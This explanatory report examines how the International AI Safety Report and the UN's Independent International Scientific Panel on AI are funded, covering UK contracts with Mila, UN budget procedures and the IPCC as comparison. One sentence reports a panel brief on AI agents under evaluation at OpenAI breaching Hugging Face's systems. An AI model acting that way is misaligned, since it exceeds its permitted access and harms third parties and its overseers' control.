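# How the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI are funded

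## The three bodies and the ways a scientific assessment can be paid for

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) are two international efforts to assess the science of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. Their experts review existing research rather than run new experiments. They judge how far to trust that research and tell policymakers what researchers know, where they disagree and what nobody has studied yet. The UK government commissions and hosts the Report. The UN General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 and gave it no new money. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a similar body for climate science, was created in 1988 and has relied on voluntary contributions since 1989, so its finances are a useful guide to what the two newer efforts may face.

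### What the three bodies produce

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the UK government, thirty nations agreed there to build a shared evidence base on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the day. An interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on 17 May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it, and representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the UN oversaw the work. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the one in New Delhi.

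The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different kinds of task, and considers only risks that arise at the frontier of what such systems can do. More than 30 people wrote it, with guidance from over 100 experts. It is intended for policymakers but does not recommend policies.

The UN panel has a wider brief. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Assembly asked for 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years, to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, plus thematic briefs as they see fit. These experts, too, are to inform policy without prescribing it. They present the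 annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties that the Assembly set up in the same resolution.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Their terms end on 11 February 2029 (Minkara, UN Information Center in Washington). The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments, and promised a first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). On 21 September 2026, it released its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (press release, Independent International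 Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

Bengio chairs the Report and, since 3 March 2026, has co-chaired the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two senior advisers to the Report's 2026 edition, also sit on the UN panel. Bengio and colleagues expect the narrower scope of the 2026 edition to make it a complement to the panel's work. The panel cites the Report in its preliminary report and takes ideas from it, including the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on AI before the evidence is in or wait for evidence that may arrive too late. UK spending on the Report therefore also pays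 indirectly for material that the UN panel uses, and if a payer did manage to slant one of the two, the other could pick up the same slant.

The IPCC works on a larger scale and at a slower pace. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it, and its members are 195 governments, according to the IPCC (2024). Their representatives take the major decisions in plenary sessions, while hundreds of scientists write the reports as volunteers. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, counts six comprehensive assessments of climate science and 14 special reports between 1990 and 2023. A seventh cycle began in July 2023. Each comprehensive assessment has parts from three working groups, which cover the physical science of the climate, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, followed by a synthesis. Five to seven years usually pass between assessments.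 The UN panel has to deliver a report every year, and the Report has so far come out about as often, so neither can spread the cost of an edition over five years.

### What an assessment costs

An assessment first needs a secretariat, the staff who organise the meetings, drafting, reviews and money. Bengio and colleagues list 14 such people for the Report, nine of them at the AI Security Institute, which is part of the UK government, and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the UN panel's secretariat and brings in staff from other UN bodies. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names people for communications, logistics, editing and drafting, fundraising, and the work of rapporteurs, who typically keep a record of discussions. A body that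 depends on donations has to use some of its staff time to raise them.

Forty experts with jobs elsewhere can agree on findings in a meeting, but an assessment also needs writers to turn those findings into text and keep the chapters consistent with one another. The Report's 2026 edition had two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a larger writing group.

Meeting in person costs much more than meeting online. In the three months after its first meeting, the UN panel held more than 60 meetings online and one in person, which lasted three days. Video calls require little beyond the participants' time. Someone has to pay for flights, hotel rooms and a venue for the in-person meeting, and the members come from countries as far apart as Cabo Verde, Chile and Japan. More than 30 members were also due in Geneva in July for the Global Dialogue. The IPCC (2026) reports that most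 of its voluntary funding goes on bringing representatives of developing countries and economies in transition to its meetings.

Longer texts cost more to translate, which may be why both AI efforts have translated their work only in part. The UK government published the Report's interim edition in English, with an executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The UN panel offers the executive summary of its preliminary report in those six languages but the full text only in English and French.

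Review takes staff time even when the reviewers are unpaid. Early drafts of the Report's 2026 edition went to outside specialists. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel of country nominees, a group of senior advisers, civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff had to send out the drafts and chase and sort the replies, which the writers then had to consider. Publication then requires copyediting, layout and checking the references, of which the UN panel's preliminary report has 386.

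The experts' time may well be the largest cost, though it is hard to find in any budget. Experts are called "unpaid" when the assessment body does not pay them, but a professor who gives two days a week to an assessment is still paid by their university.

### Four ways to cover the costs

A single government can pay for an assessment by commissioning the work, putting its own officials in the secretariat and signing contracts with suppliers, as the UK does for the Report. Only one government has to agree, which may help to explain how an interim edition could appear six months after the Bletchley Park summit. That government can also end the funding on its own.

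The UN's member states can pay jointly through assessed contributions, which each state owes under a fixed scale that takes account of what it can afford. These contributions fund the regular budget, the yearly budget of the UN Secretariat. A state cannot formally choose which report its share will pay for, and a body with a secure place in the regular budget has less need to seek donors. Getting that place is difficult because the member states have to agree to it, and some then pay their contributions late. For the UN panel, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources", which gives the Secretariat a task without additional money for it.

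Donors can pay for an assessment through voluntary contributions, which are money or help that a government, foundation or company chooses to give. The money often goes into a trust fund, an account that holds voluntary contributions for a stated purpose, apart from the regular budget. The IPCC has a trust fund, whose uses include helping experts from developing countries take part in authors' meetings, according to an IPCC brochure. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to support the UN panel, and to do so publicly.

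Supporters can also make in-kind contributions, which are staff, venues, travel or services given instead of cash. These are voluntary contributions too, but they are worth separating because the money need not pass through the accounts of the body that benefits. Peru, for example, supported the IPCC's 63rd session in this way (IPCC, 2025). On a much larger scale, the IPCC depends on technical support units, which run the daily work of its working groups. The government of the developed country that supplies a working group's co-chair hosts the unit and pays for most of it. The accounts of the IPCC's trust fund therefore understate what an IPCC assessment costs.

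Suppose an invented state, Arvenia, wants to help a new scientific panel. It lends the secretariat one of its officials for a year and continues to pay the official's salary. It also hosts a meeting in its capital and pays directly for the hall and interpreters. Both are in-kind contributions, because the panel receives help but no money. Arvenia then wires $100,000 to the panel's trust fund without conditions. This is cash support, which the panel can spend on flights, translation or anything else it needs. Finally, Arvenia wires another $100,000 for a chapter on AI in farming. This is also cash, but it is an earmarked contribution, meaning a voluntary contribution that the donor restricts to a stated purpose.

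How much the earmark matters depends on what the panel would have done without it. If the members had already planned a chapter on farming, the gift frees $100,000 of their other money without changing the report. Otherwise, the chapter exists because Arvenia wanted it, even if no Arvenian official ever sees a draft. In-kind help can be just as rigid, although the donor may not intend it. For example, a panel that is lent a conference hall but needs translators can't use the loan to hire them.

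### Security and influence

A body that publishes every year needs to know that it can pay its staff the next year, but gifts, contracts and a host government's goodwill can all run out. Age and a wide membership don't seem to prevent shortfalls, since the IPCC has both and still spent more from its trust fund in 2024 than it received in contributions. The UN panel has had little time to build a record that might persuade donors. The General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review in its eighty-second session, which opens in 2027, well before the members' terms end.

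Can the payer influence the findings? In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance: governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. A payer can upset this balance without editing the text. It may have a say in who becomes chair, or decide what the experts study, as Arvenia did with its chapter on farming. It may supply the staff who organise the drafting and review. The writers may also prefer not to annoy the payer before the next grant, though a body that is sure of next year's money risks less by doing so.

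The UK government states that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content of the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. These assurances deserve some weight, especially where they describe a rule outsiders can check, but they come from the bodies and the government whose independence is in question. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed.

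## How the UK government pays for the International AI Safety Report

Before anyone had begun to write the Report, the UK government promised, as host of the Bletchley Park summit, to provide a secretariat for the chair and the panel of country nominees. It has since paid for the work by employing civil servants to run the secretariat and through contracts with Mila, Bengio's institute, which hires and pays writers, editors and designers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was in charge of both the secretariat and the contracts until July 2026, when the government announced that it would break up the department.

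### The civil servants

The AI Security Institute runs the secretariat alongside its main work of testing advanced AI systems before their release, advising policymakers and supporting research on making AI safer. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), a short set of principles and procedures, sets out the secretariat's duties. Much of the work is administrative. The staff handle the recruitment of writers, form the advisory panel with the governments concerned, convene its meetings and keep the Report on schedule. Some of their other duties bear more directly on the Report's content. The staff advise the chair on who should write it, collate the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits and suggest how to make the text suit policymakers.

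In this team, the nine officials at the institute outnumber the five Mila staff. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a short supplement published three months before the 2026 edition, listed the same people apart from one official at the institute. The team was therefore fairly stable in the months when most of the drafting and review took place. Neither list shows how much time these people gave to the Report, which greatly affects the cost.

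### The contracts with Mila

The first contract on public record was worth £200,000, excluding value added tax. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, a purchasing team for DSIT and the energy department, published the official award notice, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The notice describes the scope in one sentence, as a final report and an interim publication. The team received one tender. It had not called for competition because, it wrote, only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", which it did not explain.

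The team concluded this contract on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim edition came out. Mila may have done the earlier work expecting to be paid later, or under another agreement, in which case £200,000 may not be everything it received for the first edition. The date is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single form, which also gives price as the award criterion even though there was only one bidder.

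For the second edition, the sum rose to £720,000. DSIT announced its plan for the contract on 23 April 2025 in *International Resource* (2025), a transparency notice. UK public bodies issue these notices before making a direct award, which is a contract given to a chosen supplier without competition. DSIT needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay technical specialists to write the Report, as well as graphic designers, language reviewers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. Mila, which knows the field, fills this role under the contract.

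DSIT awarded the contract on 19 May. Its award notice, also titled *International Resource* (2025), gives the estimated contract dates as 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026, just under ten months.

DSIT justified awarding the contract without a competition largely by citing Bengio's role as chair. Ministers had appointed him directly for the first edition, and the Secretary of State had agreed to extend the appointment by 12 months for the second. DSIT argued that the writers had to be directly accountable to him, which only contracts through his own institute, Mila, would ensure. It added that finding the right experts took technical knowledge, which Mila had because of its large concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. DSIT also classed the contract as a repeat or extension of earlier services.

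The accountability argument is partly reasonable. A chair who is accountable for a text needs to be able to direct the people writing it, and a supplier that had already produced one edition could start quickly. But people often take direction from someone outside the organisation that pays them, and DSIT could have written such an arrangement into a contract with a university. Bengio's link to Mila also looks looser than the notice implied. DSIT called him Mila's director in April 2025, but by October AAP's press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* gave his titles as scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit AI research organisation, and scientific advisor of Mila.

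Mila's own expertise is a weaker argument, at least for the writing. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists 33 writers, including the two lead writers, and gives Mila as an affiliation for only one of them, Shalaleh Rismani. The others come from universities, think tanks and research groups in several countries. Mila's researchers may have helped to choose them, but so might researchers at several other institutes. The important decision was the ministers' earlier choice of Bengio. After that, Mila was the obvious supplier, and a competition might have been little more than a formality.

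The larger contract's ten months covered the two Key Updates, in October and November 2025, and the full edition, which came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The extra publications may explain part of the increase from £200,000. The late date of the 2024 contract may also explain part of it, if that contract covered only the last months of work on the first edition. DSIT did not publish a breakdown in either of its 2025 notices.

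Spread evenly over the contract, £720,000 comes to about £72,500 a month. An equal split among the 33 writers would give each just under £22,000 and leave nothing for designers, editors or the five Mila staff in the secretariat. Actual shares would differ, because a lead writer who works on the text for most of a year does far more than a specialist who drafts a few pages, and some contributors may have taken no fee. The sum is enough to pay a small professional team, but not to pay more than 100 experts anything close to their usual rates.

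### What a full edition might cost

The contracts with Mila leave out much of the cost. They do not cover salaries, offices, computers or legal advice for the officials at the AI Security Institute. The notices mention no fee for the chair, whose duties include selecting the writers, managing the drafting, reviewing the text and presenting the findings at summits and to the media. Planning for the 2026 edition also began in February 2025, about four months before the contract started. Two advisers to the chair, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, worked on this early planning and became consultants to the team in July.

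Other organisations bear costs that do not appear in the UK's accounts. For example, the 2026 edition takes its scenarios and forecasts from new research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that studies economic policy. The governments that nominate members of the advisory panel generally also pay them, since many are officials. The Indian government hosted the summit where the 2026 edition was showcased.

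Any figure for a whole edition therefore has to be an estimate. The one below covers what the UK government might spend over a 12-month cycle. It adds the cost of the nine officials to the £720,000, which it treats as fixed. It assumes that a full-time official costs between £60,000 and £100,000 a year, including salary, employer's pension and tax contributions, and a share of office costs. These are round numbers for a team of mixed seniority in London, not official figures for this team. Because civil servants often divide their time between projects, the estimate also assumes that the nine officials' work on the Report was equivalent to between three and nine full-time jobs.

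| Officials' time on the Report | At £60,000 per full-time post | At £100,000 per full-time post |
|---|---|---|
| Three full-time posts | £900,000 | £1.02 million |
| Nine full-time posts | £1.26 million | £1.62 million |

The UK probably spent between £0.9 million and £1.6 million on the second edition. This estimate depends more on how much time officials spent on the report than on their pay. The true figure could be higher if the chair receives a fee or if DSIT paid separately for the planning months, and lower if Mila did not use the whole contract. The estimate leaves out the work of unpaid reviewers and advisers.

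The £720,000 is a small sum for a government, less than a twentieth of the £15 million or more in grant funding that the AI Security Institute reports. Cancelling the Report would save little money, but few British voters would notice if a minister did it.

### Who will pay for the next edition

The UK has only offered to host the Report temporarily. DSIT said on its web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that the UK would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". In a press release that January, it added that the choice of home would take account of talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and talks in the international network of AI safety institutes. Almost two years later, no government or organisation appears to have announced that it will take over. The UN may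 now be a less likely home than it seemed then, because it has its own panel to support.

There seems to be no public notice of a Mila contract for 2026/27 either. In November 2025, the procurement record for the £720,000 award, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), contained only the two notices from that spring. The contract was due to end on 31 March 2026, and officials would have announced a new one in about April if they had followed the previous year's schedule. They may instead have used a grant, bought the work under another title, or postponed the third edition. Bengio's 12-month extension as chair also covered only the 2025/2026 edition.

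These short commitments suit the Report's informal origins. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that governments appreciate the flexibility and informality of the AI summits. Because of this informality, the promise to keep the secretariat going is also only political, so a new government could drop it more easily than a treaty obligation.

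The UK has already rearranged the offices that run the Report. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, announced that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. The AI Security Institute and responsibility for AI strategy are to move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates work across government. The announcement does not mention the Report. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that an urgent question about the end of DSIT put the new administration under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science.

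The move could make it easier for the secretariat to get money, because it puts the secretariat close to the prime minister. It also puts the people who coordinate edits to a report on AI risks in the department that leads on AI adoption across the civil service. This may not affect the text, but the department's ministers will have more reason than before to care how alarming the next edition sounds.

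The UK's priorities had shifted earlier, on 14 February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The first full edition of the Report had come out 16 days before. The next edition dropped bias as a subject, along with environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

On balance, the evidence does not show that the UK chose the report's narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to extensive consultation and to a wish to complement other work, including that of the UN panel. Bengio has also warned for years about the most capable AI systems, so he had his own reason to focus on them. The 2026 edition kept sections on labour markets and human autonomy, which are not obvious priorities for a security institute. Still, if the UK and Bengio both wanted the narrower scope, outsiders cannot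 tell which of them decided on it.

There are some signs that the UK will want to stay involved. In November, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the AI Security Institute's work invaluable and argued that the government should protect its access to skilled people (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The committee also asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, during its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Negotiators would find it useful to have an account of the science that many governments had helped to review. But the convention is only the committee's proposal, and if the government took it up, it might well want the secretariat's experienced staff for the negotiations.

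### Safeguards against the payer's influence

The Report's main safeguard against influence from its funder is that the UK government's principles and procedures give the chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. No government has to approve the text before publication. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers of the 2026 edition, under the chair's leadership, jointly had "full discretion" over its content.

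The advisory panel lets other governments follow the process. It should meet at least twice during the work on each report and comment on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus, and if they fail, the chair, Bengio, decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK has a seat on the same terms as the other members, such as Chile and Rwanda. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser, as the UK's nominee in July 2025.

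The panel's breadth makes crude interference risky. Officials who tried to tilt the text towards British policy would have to get the change past reviewers from China, France, India and many other states, any of whom could complain in public. However, the panel no longer includes the United States, an important member. The July 2025 list included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, and none from the United States. No other country on the earlier list is missing from the later one. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US absence weakens the panel as a check, and it may also make the US a less likely source of money if the UK withdraws.

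The procedures do less to protect the chair. A minister appoints him, and the extension for the second edition lasted 12 months. The rules would stop a minister who disliked the findings from changing the text, but the minister could decline to renew the appointment, and a chair who knows this might soften a sentence without being asked. Bengio is probably harder to pressure than most, because he has a university post and a reputation that does not depend on the UK, and his removal would make news. A successor with less standing would have the same short appointment but less protection.

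Bengio also had other ties to the host. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) names him as a member of the institute's External Advisory Board, along with the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. It also presents the interim edition as one of the institute's three "products", alongside its tests of AI models and its testing software. Although the procedures put an independent chair in charge of the Report, these details suggest that the institute, at least in 2024, saw it partly as its own achievement, but they are not evidence of pressure.

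Influence through the secretariat would be harder to detect. Officials could affect the Report by suggesting one writer over another, or by the way they summarise 30 sets of comments for a busy chair. To check for this, outsiders would need to compare the final text with the drafts and comments, which the procedures do not require the secretariat to publish. The procedures call for an open process "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", which could allow the host to withhold material. DSIT stated in its 2025 transparency notice that it had prepared a conflicts assessment for the Mila contract, but did not give the contents.

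It is also unclear which rules now apply. The government wrote the detailed procedures for the interim and first full editions and said it should review and update them before any further report. The change log on the page that contains them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), shows a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no new procedures. A revised version may exist elsewhere. The 2026 edition restates the chair's responsibility and the writers' discretion, but a panel member who wanted a dissenting footnote in the third edition would need to know whether the old rule still applies.

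The Report is Crown property, but the government publishes it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt most of it if they credit the source. So if the UK stopped paying, another host could build on the 2026 edition. The new host would still have to find a chair, a staff and, if the estimate above is roughly right, about a million pounds for each edition.

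## What the General Assembly decided about money for the UN panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the UN panel and left most decisions about its funding for later. UN member states usually decide on a new task and its funding separately. They agree on a resolution that gives the Secretariat a task, and a budget committee of all the member states decides whether the work needs extra funds. By contrast, the UK government needed one department and one contract to get a second edition of the Report.

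### How a resolution normally gets money

Many resolutions start in one of the General Assembly's six Main Committees, which divide its work by subject and include every member state. The Fifth Committee handles administration and the budget. Under rule 153 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, the Secretary-General must estimate the cost of a draft resolution before the Assembly votes on it. This estimate is called the statement of programme budget implications. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small group of budget specialists, reviews it and reports to the Fifth Committee, which tells the Assembly how much extra money the draft would require. If the Assembly adopts the draft and approves the money, the sum goes into the regular budget.

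On 6 November 2024, the First Committee approved a draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The draft asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military uses of AI and summarise them in a report. Six days later, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), he estimated that this would add one document of about 50,000 words, which would cost $143,800 to issue in the UN's six official languages. He also listed $17,300 for staff assessment, a levy on UN salaries that resembles an income tax. The UN counts the levy as both spending and income, so it cancels out.

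The Secretary-General also had to consider whether his staff could do the work with the people and money they already had. He concluded that they could not. The proposed budget for 2025 had no provision for the report, and he could not identify any activity to end, postpone or cut back to make room for it.

In December, a Secretariat official and the chair of the advisory committee presented their papers to the Fifth Committee, according to the United Nations' *Delegates in Fifth Committee Consider 2025 Programme Budget Implications of Draft Resolutions* (2024). The resulting draft decision, in the UN General Assembly's *Programme budget implications relating to the programme budget for 2025* (2024), kept the figure of $143,800 and charged it to the contingency fund, which pays for tasks that states add after the Secretary-General has drawn up the budget.

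A draft decision can go through the whole procedure and still get no money. The table compares the military AI report with three other requests in the same set of drafts.

| Task | Extra need in 2025 | Draft decision |
|---|---|---|
| Report on states' views of military AI | $143,800 | Add the money |
| Study of nuclear-weapon-free zones by up to 25 experts | $420,400 | Add the money |
| Support for the convention against cybercrime, including 15 posts | $2,192,400 | Add the money |
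| Scientific panel of 21 members on the effects of nuclear war | $61,400 | Absorb the cost if possible |

The nuclear war panel most resembles the UN panel on AI, because it is also an independent group of scientists. Its budget was only $61,400, but the Secretariat was still expected to absorb the cost, perhaps because the sum seemed small enough to fit within existing funds. The committee's draft did at least state the cost of the work, and it required the Secretariat to report any spending it failed to absorb.

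### The cost statement of August 2025

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 in plenary, without sending it to a Main Committee. In paragraph 10, it asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence.

Rule 153 applies in plenary too. Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025, a representative of the Secretariat read out a cost statement. The statement appears in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript rather than the official record. The representative estimated that some of the new activities would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. The Secretariat would try to absorb the $12,800, so the resolution had no budget implications for 2025. This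 is probably why the Assembly could adopt it without waiting for the Fifth Committee.

The estimate left out most of what makes an assessment expensive. It excluded travel and daily allowances for the panel's members and other participants, because the Secretariat assumed that donors would cover these expenses. The Secretariat could not yet estimate the cost of the meetings, because nobody had decided on their dates, locations or the services they would need. Judging by the paragraph numbers in the transcript, it also had not estimated the cost of the panel's reports, its updates to the Assembly or the annual Global Dialogue.

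The annual figure is therefore a minimum for part of the work, and it is low even as a minimum. The study of nuclear-weapon-free zones needed at least four times as much for a group of up to 25 experts, although the two estimates may not cover the same things. The estimate for the military AI report works out at about $2.90 per word of the original, including translation. At that rate, $100,000 would pay for a document of roughly 35,000 words and nothing else. The small sum for documents may help explain why the panel's full preliminary report is available in only two of the six languages.

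The words "within existing resources" did not rule out new money. The representative said that the Secretariat might request more money for 2026 through revised estimates, which go to the Fifth Committee after the main budget proposal. Any needs for 2027 and later would appear in the budget proposals for those years. The Secretary-General would estimate the cost of the panel's meetings once the panel had settled their format. It is unclear whether the Secretariat made the request for 2026. The Secretary-General did not mention one the following February, when a reporter asked him how he would pay for the panel.

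The representative ended by warning that the Secretariat's ability to carry out the resolution would depend on having enough cash, including from voluntary contributions. So states knew before they adopted the resolution that the Secretariat did not expect to pay for the panel from the regular budget alone.

Only the UK commented on the cost. Its delegate regretted that member states could not have "full clarity" about it and said that the UK would want to contain costs as the details took shape. At the time, the UK was paying Mila £720,000 to help produce the Report, about ten times the upper estimate for the UN panel. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, omits the cost statement, so anyone who relied on it could easily conclude that nobody had estimated the panel's cost.

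### How the funding clauses changed during the negotiations

Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the negotiations, which began in January 2025, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Money hardly featured at first. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of the early consultations, describes a secretariat within the UN that would work with UN agencies and a panel that would publish online in all six official languages. It does not specify who would pay for the secretariat or the publishing.

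The co-facilitators issued their first full draft, known as the zero draft, on 19 March. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), by the civil society digital policy project CADE, they asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat that would draw on ODET, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The zero draft also provided for more people, with an expert committee of 20 and an advisory committee of 40.

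The first revision, of 15 May, had a single panel of 40, but the co-facilitators added other bodies. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a Plenary on AI, a new subsidiary of the Assembly that would meet twice a year, and a 20-member committee to appoint the experts. Both would have needed staff, and the Plenary would also have needed interpreters and documents.

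By 4 June, three weeks later, the co-facilitators had removed the appointment committee, the Plenary and the names of the three organisations, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains. The second revision replaced the names with a general request for support "within existing resources and mandate", which CADE thought would allow more flexible implementation. The change also meant that no organisation had a written duty to lend staff to the panel, but the same three bodies later agreed to supply them.

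The second revision also appealed to donors for voluntary contributions, but did not require anyone to disclose them. In the UN General Assembly's third revision, on 24 June, the co-facilitators added that contributions should be public. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) described this as a greater emphasis on transparency in funding. Without the change, an AI company could have helped pay for an assessment of its own products without readers knowing. The third revision also introduced the reference to the Inter-Agency Working Group, which gave the Secretary-General a possible source of staff but no money to pay them.

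The UN General Assembly's fourth revision, of 17 July, repeated the funding clauses word for word. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) shows that a fifth revision followed on 1 August and that the President circulated a final draft later that month. The funding clauses in the adopted text differ from those in the fourth revision only in minor wording.

It is harder to tell which states asked for these changes. No delegation took credit for "within existing resources" at the adoption, and what delegations say after a deal doesn't reliably show what they demanded before it. The UK's remarks suggest that it would have welcomed the phrase. The European Union's delegate, who found the talks tougher than expected and the final text not entirely satisfying, emphasised the panel's scientific independence instead.

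Developing countries had wanted measures that would probably have cost more. In a joint statement with China, the Group of 77 (2025), their main bloc, put help with building skills and institutions first. It also asked for a meaningful part in nominations and for the panel and the Dialogue to continue under a strong intergovernmental framework. According to the United Nations transcript, Iran's delegate complained that negotiators had largely disregarded the group's priorities, including a plenary body through which governments could engage with the panel, and fellowships to help people from developing countries take part. The adopted resolution has no fellowships but encourages donors to offer travel support, so participation by people from poorer countries depends partly on donors.

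### Existing resources in a year of cuts

The Secretariat's existing resources shrank soon after the Assembly told the panel to rely on them. UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025) reported that the UN would cut 2,900 positions from 1 January 2026. The Assembly adopted the budget on 30 December 2025 without a vote, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

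Even $100,000 a year would have been about 0.003% of that budget, so the states were probably not worried about the sum, at least for the part of the work that the Secretariat had costed. They were trying to stop new tasks in general from adding to the budget. In the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), dated 28 December, they asked the Secretary-General to absorb the cost of new mandates "within existing resources where appropriate". The Assembly adopted a resolution under that title along with the budget. Paragraph 10 had applied the same policy to the panel four months before that draft.

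The draft also refused ODET a new post for an associate programme management officer, one of the lowest professional grades. It does not give the purpose of the post, which may have had nothing to do with the panel, but ODET coordinates the panel's secretariat and could not count on the extra junior official. ODET had not started with generous resources either. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* records that when states asked for the office in the Global Digital Compact, they wanted it to build on the activities and resources of the Secretary-General's existing technology envoy.

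Other parts of the draft affect the help the panel can get from the rest of the Secretariat. The budget assumes that 10.3% of professional posts will be vacant, so many offices have fewer people than their staffing tables list. The draft cuts staff travel by a further $3.8 million and raises the workload standards for translators and other language staff by 20%. From 2027, the Assembly would stop adjusting the regular budget for inflation and exchange rates until it has reviewed the yearly budget cycle. An office whose budget stays the same in dollars will then be able to do a little less each year.

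The draft urges the Secretary-General to give states timely information about the cost of a resolution before they adopt it and, on request, during negotiations. The UK had complained in August about the lack of such information. The provision might have helped if it had existed earlier, but the Secretariat still could not have properly estimated the cost of the panel's meetings, because the negotiators had not specified how many there would be or where they would be held.

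Even with an approved budget, the UN may lack the cash to spend, because some member states pay late or not in full. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state in arrears loses its vote in the General Assembly, but only once it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two full years. Earlier on the morning the Assembly created the panel, during a debate on the Security Council, Cuba's delegate accused an unnamed delegation, clearly that of the United States, of causing the UN's financial problems by not paying its contributions for a long time.

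On 4 February 2026, Sherwin Bryce-Pease, a South African television journalist, read out paragraph 10 to Secretary-General António Guterres, remarked that there were no resources, and pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue. Bryce-Pease asked how a system without money could support the panel. Guterres replied, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding for this purpose". He expected member states to pay their dues and to change the UN's financial rules so that it could keep working. When then asked whether the United States would pay, he said that "obligations are obligations".

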